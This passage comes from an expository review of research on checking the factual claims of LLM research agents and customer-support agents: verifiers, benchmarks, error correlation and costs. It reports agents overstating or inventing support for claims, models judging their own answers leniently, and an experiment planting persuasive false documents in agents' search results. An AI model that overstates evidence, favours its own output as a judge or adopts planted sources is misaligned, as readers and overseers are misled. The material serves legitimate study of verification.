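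To test the automatic labels, Hirsch and colleagues had two people label each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, with a third settling disagreements. The automatic labels matched the final human labels for 76% of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the two people. The automatic labels are therefore good enough to show where a system is weak, but not good enough to rely on for any one sentence.

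The traces also show how an unsupported claim can acquire credible-looking citations. In one AI-Q run, the searcher wrote that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into joint databases. None of the pages it was summarising contained this claim. The researcher repeated it and attached links to real articles about the office, and the orchestrator put a softer version in the report and kept the links.

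### Keeping a record of each claim's support

In November, Cao and Dou measured how unsupported claims change as agents pass them on (*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 2026). They took claims that FEVER's annotators had marked as lacking enough information and sent each one through a chain of five agents. Each agent had to write "a concise verified summary" for the next, but none had new evidence to verify the claim with. In some chains, the agents received only the previous summary. In others, they also received, and had to return, a record of the claim's support status, source, evidence and history.

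| | Same meaning after five agents | Unsupported additions, as a share of the final text |
|---|---|---|
| One model throughout, text only | 62.7% | 31.1% |
| One model throughout, with the record | 97.0% | 2.1% |
| Five different models, text only | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| Five different models, with the record | 95.7% | 2.9% |

The record greatly reduced distortion, but each claim was just as unsupported at the end of the chain as at the start. Agents with the record also had to return the claim in a separate field, which may have reduced distortion by encouraging them to copy it. Cao and Dou don't separate this effect from the effect of the support status. All five models were small, and stronger ones might distort the claims less even without a record.

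Such a record would help a deep research agent mainly by letting the orchestrator see "not enough information" beside a claim and leave the claim out. Cao and Dou's experiment doesn't show whether an orchestrator would do this, because their chains had to pass on every claim.

### When the source is false or unsuitable

If a source is false, an agent can report it accurately, cite it correctly and still mislead the reader. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how easily this happens. They chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a model write credible-looking documents to support it. They then added these documents to the search results of two open-source research agents, each running on three models. No report adopted the false conclusion without these documents, but 54.7% did when a single one was added.

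In a version of the test with three documents, the rate was 61.0% for documents that looked like research papers and 37.5% for those that looked like social media posts. Timing had a larger effect than format. Documents misled the agent in 40.5% of reports when they appeared at the start of the research, and in 85.5% when they appeared just before it wrote its conclusions, which left it little chance to find anything that contradicted them.

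Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search tools had all judged misleading when asked to check them. Three of those models then ran the research agents and still often adopted the documents' false conclusions. This is strong evidence for checking claims against other sources, because these conclusions would pass a test of whether the cited document supports them. But having a second agent search for evidence on each claim in the finished report wasn't reliable either. On one of the two research agents, it reduced adoption from between 60% and 76% with no defence to between 20% and 58%, depending on the model. The second agent used the same contaminated search results, which made its task harder.

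Zhu and colleagues designed the documents to persuade, so these rates don't show how often false sources mislead agents in normal use. Unsuitable sources are a more everyday problem. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums and evaluated 761,495 of the models' citations. A judge model rated how well each sentence matched its source. It also classified the source and the subject, and a table approved by experts showed how suitable each type of source was for each subject. A personal blog, for example, scores poorly on a medical question.

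By these ratings, 30.6% of the citations distorted their source and 27.1% used an unsuitable kind of source. Most of the unsuitable citations (19.8% of all citations) had no other fault, so a check limited to whether the source supports the claim would pass nearly all of them.

The models that represented their sources most faithfully often cited less suitable ones. Claude Haiku distorted 12.3% of its sources, compared with 42.3% for GPT-5, but 30.1% of Claude Haiku's sources were unsuitable, compared with 8.0% of GPT-5's. This makes it hard to rank the models by the reliability of their citations.

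An unsuitable source doesn't make a claim false, however. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, even though Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health and Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs. The ratings also depend on the type of source, not its content, so a careful blog post scores no better than a careless one.

Even a research paper can be hard to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% had the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. If an agent cites the output of such a system, the citation may lead to a result that nobody else can confirm.

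### SmoothScore: conclusions stronger than their evidence

A report can also overstate sources that are accurate and well chosen. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. In a smoothed claim, the agent combines several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of its conclusion, but the conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. A verifier that gives a yes or no for each source can easily miss this, because each source may partly support the claim.

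Their method, SmoothScore, appeared in October. It has four main steps:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight of them, and keeps any hedges and conditions.
2. For each conclusion, a support agent reads all the documents the report cites and copies out evidence in its favour. A sceptic agent reads the same documents for evidence that contradicts or limits it. The sceptic labels evidence separately if it only confirms a limitation that the conclusion already admits, so that a careful claim isn't penalised for its own caveats.
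3. Another model groups the evidence by the point it addresses, such as cost or accuracy, so that findings for and against the same point are together.
4. A judge model works out the smallest change that would make the conclusion fit the evidence, and this determines the score.

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty or another important part, but keep the general direction |
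| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present it as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

If the only evidence is the test of six machines, the claim "The D40 is the quietest dishwasher you can buy" would probably score 3 because it needs a narrower scope. It might score 4 if the report also cites a test in which the D40 was louder than a rival.

One real report discussed how an AI model can learn new tasks without losing what it already knows. It concluded that protection for old knowledge "should be soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". This conclusion scored 4 because the cited papers also contained evidence that permanent freezing works.

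Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions from four benchmarks. The ranges below show each system's lowest and highest result across the benchmarks. A score of 3 or more means the agent materially overstated the evidence.

| System | Mean score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
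| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 2.49–2.70 | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 23–35% |

In every combination of system and benchmark, at least 22% of the conclusions were materially overstated. Scores of 5 were rare for most systems, so the usual problem is exaggeration rather than a baseless conclusion. Gemini Deep Research cited the most documents and wrote the longest reports on all four benchmarks. But within each system, reports with more citations didn't score noticeably worse, so the number of sources alone probably doesn't explain Gemini's results.

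The exact rates depend on fine judgments about wording. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims and agreed exactly on 58% of them and to within one point on 96%. The judge model agreed exactly with one of these researchers on 56%. That researcher gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge scored 3 or more. The researcher's mean scores for the systems were also closer together, at 2.71 for Gemini and 1.96 for Luna, compared with the judge's 3.04 and 1.71 on the same claims. Both put the systems in the same order, so the ranking is more dependable than the percentages.

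Smoothing seems to happen partly because agents don't read the pages they cite. On one benchmark, Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned, which for Luna was typically an extract of fewer than 600 characters. A study's limitations often appear only in the full text.

Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave each model the full text of the documents it had cited, instructions to match its claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

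| Model | Original | Instructions only | Full documents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 26% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 44% | 51% | 25% |

Doing both removed more than half of the overstated conclusions. This fits Chaganti's finding that a model supports its claims better when it sees more of each source. It is also encouraging for people who favour citations, because the improvement came from a closer reading of sources the agent had already found, without any outside search.

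However, SmoothScore counts only the cited documents as evidence. An agent that cites one misleading paper, reports it accurately and ignores three good ones can still score 1. This selection is hard to detect from the report because the ignored papers do not appear in it. Singha Roy and colleagues note that *DeepTRACE*, an audit of research agents, found that the agents remain one-sided on debatable questions.

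### What evidence would settle the dispute

The most useful figure would be the share of claims supported by their cited sources that are false in ordinary agent reports. Onweller and colleagues measure whether sources support claims, but not whether the claims are true, while Zhu and colleagues measure the effect of falsehoods they planted. Researchers could estimate the missing figure from a random sample of claims in current agents' reports. One group would check each claim against its cited source. Experts who couldn't see the citations or the first group's verdicts would then use any evidence they could find to decide whether the claim was true.

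Suppose the cited sources support 600 of 1,000 claims. A supporting citation would be enough for most purposes if the experts found that 6 of the 600 were false (1%), but clearly not if they found that 90 were (15%). If about the same share of the other 400 were false, the citation check wouldn't help distinguish true claims from false ones, though it would still help readers find the source.

The same sample could show which further checks are worthwhile. Researchers could count how many false but well-cited claims rating the source would catch, and how many would need a search for contrary evidence. They would also have to count the true claims that each check rejected. DEER, a benchmark for research reports, already verifies both cited and uncited claims and rates the quality of the evidence, and DeepFact checks claims against the wider literature.

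The results would need to be separate for each subject, because a well-cited claim about the wording of a law is probably false much less often than one about a dietary supplement. Many of the available pages about a supplement come from companies that sell it.

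## Can the verifier itself be trusted?

Every check described so far can give a wrong verdict. Supporters of automatic verifiers argue that an imperfect check still removes many errors. Sceptics reply that the verifier is usually another language model, which may make the same mistakes as the agent, and that it will also reject many true statements.

### How many flags are right

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. The verifier catches 60% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It flags 30 false claims and about 48 true ones, so 30 of its roughly 78 flags are correct. It misses the other 20 false claims.

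If *q* is the share of claims that are false, *c* the share of those that the verifier catches, and *r* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *qc* / (*qc* + (1 − *q*)*r*)

The same verifier gives very different results as errors become rarer:

| False claims per 1,000 | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Flags that are right | False claims passed |
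|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 75% | 80 |
| 50 | 30 | 48 | 39% | 20 |
| 10 | 6 | 50 | 11% | 4 |

With these rates, if fewer than about 8% of the claims are false, most flags are wrong, and an agent that deleted every flagged claim would delete more true claims than false ones.

When errors are rare, reducing wrong flags raises the share of flags that are correct more than catching extra errors does. In the example with 50 false claims, raising the catch rate from 60% to 90% brings that share to 49%. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 1% brings it to 76%, but 20 false claims still get through because the catch rate stays at 60%.

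A catch rate of 60% is better than some verifiers manage, including those that screened memory records in the DerivAudit experiments.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

One remedy is to add a second verifier and accept only the claims that both pass. If each passes 40% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, both will pass only 16%, or 8 of the 50 false claims. If they always make the same mistakes, 20 will still get through, as with one verifier.

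Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then the share that both accept is

*F* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

They measured *ρ* for 15 open-weight models from five families, including Llama and Qwen. With one kind of probe on the models' activations, *ρ* averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. In the example, about 12 of the 50 false claims would get through at the first correlation and about 11 at the second. The second verifier is therefore useful, but choosing it from another family stops only about one more false claim.

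Gorbett and colleagues found that whether two models came from the same family made little difference to how often they shared errors. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. With another kind of probe, the rate was slightly higher for different families (8.9%) than for the same family (8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer should test particular pairs and look for accurate models before worrying about who made them. The models judged fixed claims with reasoning switched off, and errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing.

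A program can detect some of the errors two models share without knowing the right answers. It shows both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". If both models accept both sentences, they share an error, because one of the sentences must be false. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their outputs, depending on the dataset. It can't detect an error when both models accept the false sentence and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

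Adding still more models brings little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to a verifier's job. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 votes. However many judges join, the total can't pass 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On the main dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On another, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time on the main dataset, whereas nine independent judges would almost never be wrong together.

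Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. The judges were also mostly models from 2024 and 2025. But better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. The problem also occurs in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

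### Models that judge their own answers

A developer may also use the same model to write an answer and to check it, and models tend to rate their own answers too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by margins ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

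Showing who wrote each answer reduced the models' preference for their own answers by only about 0.09 places. Hiding names is therefore not much of a safeguard, and the models may be responding to a familiar style. Ansari and colleagues compare each model's rankings with those of the other models, because their review by doctors is incomplete. A model that ranks its own answer higher than the others do may sometimes be right.

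*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoids this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. It divides a judge's false support rate on its own output by its rate on the output of unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 means the judge is more lenient with itself. On the coding tests, the ratio was clearly above 1 for 8 of the 12 judges. It was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

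GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, so its ratio compares small error rates. The leniency may also have a cause other than favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a programming problem when writing code will probably misunderstand it again when judging that code. On a set of simple instructions such as "no commas", most judges were again more lenient with their own output, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. A majority vote among five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

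*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that a model from another family often checks output better than the model that wrote it, and that stronger models are worse at checking their own output but better at checking that of other families. This is compatible with Gorbett and colleagues' result, because none of the models they tested had written the claims it judged. The support agent's developer should therefore have a different model check the agent's replies, but shouldn't expect that model's errors to be independent.

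### MARCH: hiding the answer from the checker

Another way to stop a verifier from approving a plausible answer is to keep the answer out of its sight. Chain-of-Verification does this with a model's draft. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, published in March, use the idea to train a model that answers from retrieved documents. One model plays three roles:

1. The solver reads the documents and answers the user's question.
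2. The proposer turns the solver's answer into short questions, each with the answer that the solver gave. Most of them concern numbers.
3. The checker receives the short questions and the documents, but not the solver's answer. It answers the questions several times, and the most common answers count.
4. A program compares the two sets of answers. The reward is 0 if they all match and −1 if any of them differ.

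Suppose the solver tells a customer that they have 30 days to return a dishwasher. The proposer writes, "How many days does a customer have to return a dishwasher?" and records the answer "30". The checker reads the policy, finds the 14-day rule for appliances and answers "14". Because the answers differ, the reward is −1, and training makes such answers less likely. Training adjusts the model on both the solver's and the checker's text and needs no human labels.

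Li and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and trained one version on biomedical questions and another on general ones.

| Test | Before training | Biomedical training | General training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers consistent with the documents, RAGTruth and FaithBench | 55.2% | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| Answers consistent with the document, FACTS Grounding | 57.1% | 85.2% | 80.1% |
| Accuracy when judging other answers, ContextualJudgeBench | 29.7% | 52.3% | 51.6% |

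Biomedical training raised the average score on seven tests from 39.8% to 53.9% when it adjusted only the solver, and to 59.1% when it also adjusted the checker. The main comparisons don't include a checker that can see the solver's answer, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from hiding that answer. Li and colleagues also chose the saved version of the model that scored best on the evaluation tests, which makes the results somewhat better than they would be on new tests.

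The reward measures whether a model's outputs agree with each other. If the solver and the checker misread a table in the same way, the answer gets full reward. An answer also gets full reward if the proposer extracts no questions from it, which could teach the model to leave out figures.

### HALUCHECK: finding, locating and correcting errors

A verifier that detects an error in a text is of limited use unless it can also locate and correct the error. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, test all three abilities with HALUCHECK, a benchmark released in November. They had language models insert errors into factual texts and records of agents' runs, in English and Chinese, which produced about 42,000 pairs of correct and altered versions.

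Fourteen models then judged a sample. They could answer "uncertain" for half a point, so a model that always did so would score 50%. These are some of the English results, all in per cent:

| Model | Verdicts on texts | Locating the wrong words (F1) | Correcting the errors located | Verdicts on agent runs | Finding the first faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 73.0 | 86.0 | 72.3 | 76.2 |
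| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 42.9 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1 | 47.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3 | 42.6 | 57.2 | 70.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 25.4 | 15.0 | 66.6 | 65.3 |

Most models were much better at noticing that a text was wrong than at locating the error. Because "uncertain" answers earned half a point, the scores also don't show how much the models differed in caution. GPT-5 Mini answered "uncertain" on 56% of the texts, and its score implies that it was right about 84% of the time on the rest. GPT-5.4 answered "uncertain" on 16% and was right about 75% of the time on the rest.

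The models judged the texts without a search engine, so a wrong verdict could reflect missing knowledge. Missing knowledge doesn't explain wrong verdicts on the agent runs, which contain the tool outputs that the agent misread or ignored. Even so, the best English score was 72.4%, and the best Chinese score was 64.6%. On the Chinese runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro never answered "uncertain" and scored exactly 50%, the same score a model would get by giving every run the same verdict.

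Inserted errors may be easier to trace than natural ones. The best model found the first faulty step in 76% of HALUCHECK's faulty English runs, compared with 41% in AgentHallu, although the AgentHallu cases were deliberately hard. After Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 5,000 HALUCHECK pairs, the models did better on HALUCHECK but worse on English texts and agent runs from other benchmarks. A verifier trained on artificial errors therefore needs testing on natural ones.

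### DeepFact: are people a sound standard?

Most tests of verifiers treat human judgments as the correct answers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether specialists' judgments are reliable enough for this. The participants were PhD-level researchers in fields such as public health and control theory. Each wrote research questions in their own area, received reports on them from deep research agents, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

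About a quarter of the claims they then checked were hidden tests with known answers. Huang and colleagues made most of these by altering a sentence from a report. For example, one sentence put antibiotic resistance genes at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells, and the altered version put them at one per 300.

Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden test claims correctly. Of those claims, 120 contained a planted error, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors. They could use the web and had a financial incentive to do well, but a single claim can take hours to check.

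Huang and colleagues then tried a procedure called Audit-then-Score:

1. The specialist's verdict and reasons become the first version of the benchmark.
2. An agent checks the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with the benchmark, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. The specialist compares the two arguments and accepts the stronger one.
4. The accepted changes go into the next version of the benchmark, and only then does the agent receive its score.

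The specialists worked alone in the first round, then went through three rounds of auditing, each with a stronger agent. They knew the agents could be wrong.

| Round | Right on the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 60.8% |
| After auditing SmolAgents, running on GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| After auditing DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1 | about 86% |
| After auditing DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-5 | 90.9% |

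The specialists didn't just copy the agent. In a breakdown whose totals match the first audit, the agent was right on about 73% of the hidden tests, and the specialists ended up more accurate than both the agent and their own earlier verdicts. They changed their verdict in four out of five cases where they were wrong and the agent was right, but in only one out of six where they were right and the agent was wrong.

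On 11% of the tests, both were wrong at first, and the specialists corrected none of those. Audit-then-Score therefore has the same weakness as a pair of models, because it depends on disagreement to reveal errors. The specialists also saw the same claims in each round, and no comparison group rechecked them without an agent's help, so part of the improvement may come from rechecking alone.

### DeepFact-Eval and its lead over SAFE

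DeepFact-Eval, the verifier in the last two rounds, reads the whole report to work out what a claim means. It writes several search queries, summarises the documents they return, then asks follow-up questions about each document to recover details the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more before giving a verdict.

DeepFact-Eval was right on 83.4% of the 621 claims in the finished test set and SAFE on 55.9%, with both using GPT-4.1. The two error rates can also be estimated from the published figures. The comparison includes GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking claims.

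| Verifier | Accuracy | False rejection rate | False support rate (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | about 20% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | about 70% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | about 20% |

Nearly all of DeepFact-Eval's 27.5-point lead over SAFE comes from accepting more true claims. SAFE relies on short search extracts, which often don't contain the evidence for a specialist's claim. It also judges the parts of a sentence separately, and one rejected part was enough to reject the whole sentence. DeepFact-Eval is not clearly better than SAFE at catching false claims, though it is far more practical to use. GPT-Researcher's accuracy looks respectable only because most of the claims in the test set were true.

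DeepFact-Eval also had an advantage in this comparison because its proposals had helped revise the labels. A specialist had to approve each revision, and the answers to the hidden tests never changed, but the labels may still be biased towards the evidence that DeepFact-Eval tends to find.

Older benchmarks have faulty labels too. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 29 of 188 SciFact labels, and in 12 of those cases the scientific abstract supplied with the claim didn't support the label. Some of the errors that studies attribute to verifiers are therefore probably labeling errors, which matter more as verifiers improve.

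### When the evidence is wrong or sources conflict

A verifier can also read its evidence correctly and still reach a false verdict. SciFact includes the claim that ADHD medications don't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, and a 2011 study supports it. Huang and colleagues point to a 2024 study with a longer follow-up that found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease more generally. A verifier that finds only the 2011 study will accept the claim on good evidence, with no sign that a later study complicates it.

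Machine-written pages, like the false documents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, make this problem worse. Because models make many of the same mistakes, a verifier may also be especially likely to accept an error on a page that another model wrote.

Verifiers follow different rules when sources conflict. In DeepFact, a claim counts as supported only if no equally or more credible source contradicts any part of it, and the claim is inconclusive if the evidence can't resolve a conflict. The verifier in *LongSearchEval* (2026) doesn't generally favor official or primary sources and has no separate verdict for an unresolved conflict. *CoVer* (2026) looks for consensus among the pieces of evidence instead of estimating how credible each source is. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas, 2026) searches Wikipedia, PubMed and Google for both the claim and its negation, then shows the user where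 the sources disagree.

The choice of model also matters. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) compared seven models and found that they differ in how they weigh retrieved evidence against their prior beliefs, so two verifiers could give different verdicts after reading the same pages under the same rule.

Suppose three blogs report that Norvik has recalled the D40, while Norvik's own notice lists only the D45. A verifier that counts pages will accept the blogs' claim, even if all three copied the same chatbot's answer. One that prefers official sources will correctly reject it, but if it applies the same preference to every claim, it will also accept Norvik's advertising about how quiet the D40 is. The support agent's verifier needs rules for which source has authority over each kind of claim, and it needs to return "not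 settled" when no source has authority and the available sources disagree.

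## Is verification worth its cost in deployed systems?

Checking claims takes money, time and attention, and developers disagree about how much of it a deployed system should do. Some want to check every claim, because each check costs little and errors often turn up in sentences nobody thought risky. Others would check only the claims that could do real harm, since a customer who asks how to clean a dishwasher filter shouldn't have to wait for a search. Still others would leave the last check to the person responsible for the result, such as the lawyer who signs a brief or the doctor who signs a discharge summary.

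### When a check pays for itself

Let *q* be the chance that a claim is false, *H* the harm that a check would prevent if the claim is false, and *k* the cost of the check. The check is worth doing when

*q* × *H* > *k*

The figures below for the support agent are invented:

| Claim | Chance it is false | Harm if false | Expected harm | Check and its cost | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
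| "I have opened the refund" | 1% | $40 | $0.40 | Read the tool log, under $0.001 | Yes |
| "The recall doesn't cover the D40" | 1% | $10,000 | $100 | A staff member reads the latest notice, $2 | Yes |
| "Rinse the filter once a month" | 5% | $0.10 | $0.005 | Web search and a judge model, $0.02 | No |

The tip about the filter is the claim most likely to be wrong, but a wrong tip does the customer almost no harm. The agent is rarely wrong about recalls, yet even a 1% chance of leaving a dangerous dishwasher in someone's kitchen justifies having a staff member spend a few minutes checking. Checking also prevents more harm if it happens before the agent acts. If the agent has already sent a refund that the shop didn't owe, checking the delivery date helps much less than it would have a minute earlier.

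Running a judge model can cost very little. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a system at Disney in which Gemini 3 Flash judges whether a streaming service's recommendations suited the viewer. The estimated cost was $321 for 96,801 sessions on one platform and $250 for 101,594 on another, or about a quarter to a third of a cent per session. Checking facts costs more if it requires searches, and the number of searches varies widely, from about 3 per text for EAVer to 107 for SAFE. Assuming each search costs half a cent, the searches for one text would cost about 1.5 cents with EAVer and 53 cents with SAFE.

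Verification delays matter more in some settings than in others. Comparing a reply with a tool receipt takes milliseconds. *Artificial Authority*, an article on model judges in healthcare, cites work by Croxford and colleagues in which a model rated a clinical summary in 22 seconds, while physicians took around 10 minutes. A 22-second wait would hardly matter before a hospital discharge, but customers would notice it in a live chat.

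Verification also loses correct answers when it makes the system decline to give them. Based on the figures for SIRIN's two gates, this happened on about 12 of every 100 questions. The largest expense is usually the time people spend handling what the verifier flags.

### Customer service: LinkedIn and others

LinkedIn keeps much of this cost away from the customer by doing most of its checking outside the conversation. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, describe the system, which they published in August. It has three parts that bear on false statements:

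- **Dated snapshots.** The agent searches a collection of help articles, learning content and product documentation. The system tags each document with its product, language and snapshot date. When the collection is refreshed, a pointer moves to the newest snapshot, so the search stops returning old articles, but engineers can still see what the agent read last month.
- **Versioned memory.** The agent carries over nothing from one session to the next. Longer-lived knowledge enters only as a numbered version that has passed an evaluation, and engineers can go back to an earlier version if it causes trouble.
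- **Groundedness scoring.** A judge model, GPT-4.1, scores whether replies rest on the retrieved articles. These scores guide a program that rewrites the agent's prompt, usually once a week. A new prompt goes live in stages, after tests against the old one.

Scoring the agent's replies mainly improves later versions of the agent rather than blocking individual replies. Customers don't have to wait for each reply to be scored, but a false one can reach them first.

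Wang and colleagues compared the full agent with three simpler ones on 100 past support interactions, running each interaction several times:

| Set-up | Replies with a hallucination | Complete replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 5.3% | 78.7% |
| Agent with retrieval, ReAct style | 4.8% | 79.0% |
| Agent with retrieval, OpenAI tools | 6.2% | 75.0% |
| Full LinkedIn agent | under 0.1% | 87.8% |

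They attribute the drop to instructions that make the agent base its reply on the retrieved articles rather than on what the model learned in training. Complete replies also became more common, which is encouraging because an agent can easily avoid hallucinations by saying less.

The 0.1% figure is much more precise than 100 interactions allow. If none of 100 independent interactions produced a hallucination, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Repeating each interaction helps only a little, because an agent that handles a question well once will probably do so again. The judge also counted a reply as hallucinated only if it contained a claim that the retrieved articles didn't support. A reply that repeats an out-of-date article passes, so the result concerns faithfulness to the articles, not factuality. On another 100 chats, the automatic evaluation matched human labels 87%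 of the time, which fell to 76% without the groundedness score.

LinkedIn then ran a two-week trial with live traffic, randomly assigning users to the old agent or the new one.

| Measure | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Product and technical questions resolved without staff | 33.7% | 42.7% |
| Cancellations completed without staff | 61.9% | 66.6% |
| Conversations sent to the right staff team | 38.2% | 68.8% |

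The new agent handled 45,669 conversations about product and technical questions, so a gain of 9 points spares staff from taking over about 4,100 of them. But the trial didn't measure hallucinations, and a customer who believes a false answer and leaves may count as a success. Customer satisfaction and thumbs-down ratings didn't get worse, which is mildly reassuring, though a customer may take weeks to discover that an answer was wrong. The trial also changed the prompt, the retrieval and the evaluation together, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from checking.

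The British bank NatWest screens its AI agent's replies as the agent produces them. The agent asks customers about fraud, scams and disputed payments and sends each case to the right team. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner et al., 2026) reports that the output filters identified hallucinated content with over 95% accuracy. The test used prepared pairs of good and bad replies rather than live conversations, where bad replies are presumably much rarer. If 10 of every 1,000 live replies contain a hallucination, and the filters are right 95% of the time on both good and bad replies, they would flag about 59 replies per 1,000, and about 50 of those flags would be wrong.

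Exact checks avoid most of these false alarms. At Disney, an early run of the system that reads the judge's verdicts generated 904 nonexistent session IDs and attached real collection names to them. A program now deletes any ID that isn't in the input. This takes one comparison per ID and can't reject a genuine ID that was copied correctly.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta staff interpret product experiments. The model decides which analyses to run, but ordinary code computes every number the agent reports. A formal report goes out only if each table and figure refers to the output of an analysis tool. When Meta connected the same agent to a question-and-answer forum, where this requirement didn't apply, a judge model found that its answers were correct "meaningfully" less often.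 Daley and colleagues don't give the size of the drop, and the forum questions may simply have been harder.

This reliability took a lot of engineering. The agent has 97 skills, or sets of instructions for particular tasks, and 52 of them concern whether a result can be trusted. Yet 45% of users' requests are only to fetch results. Daley and colleagues think the effort was justified because a fetched number is little use if people can't rely on it.

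### Law: what a citation lookup catches

Legal citations should be an easy case for verification, because a brief may contain a few dozen, public databases list the real ones, and a false one can lead to a fine. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers over a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT.

The Free Law Project, an American non-profit organisation that publishes court records, offers a free lookup tool. Its software for developers can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flag any it can't find. In November, Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, set out which errors this catches and which need something else:

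| Error | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A citation lookup |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | Reading the case |
| A later court overturned the case or set it aside | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a case |
| The argument concedes too much or leaves out a strong point | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

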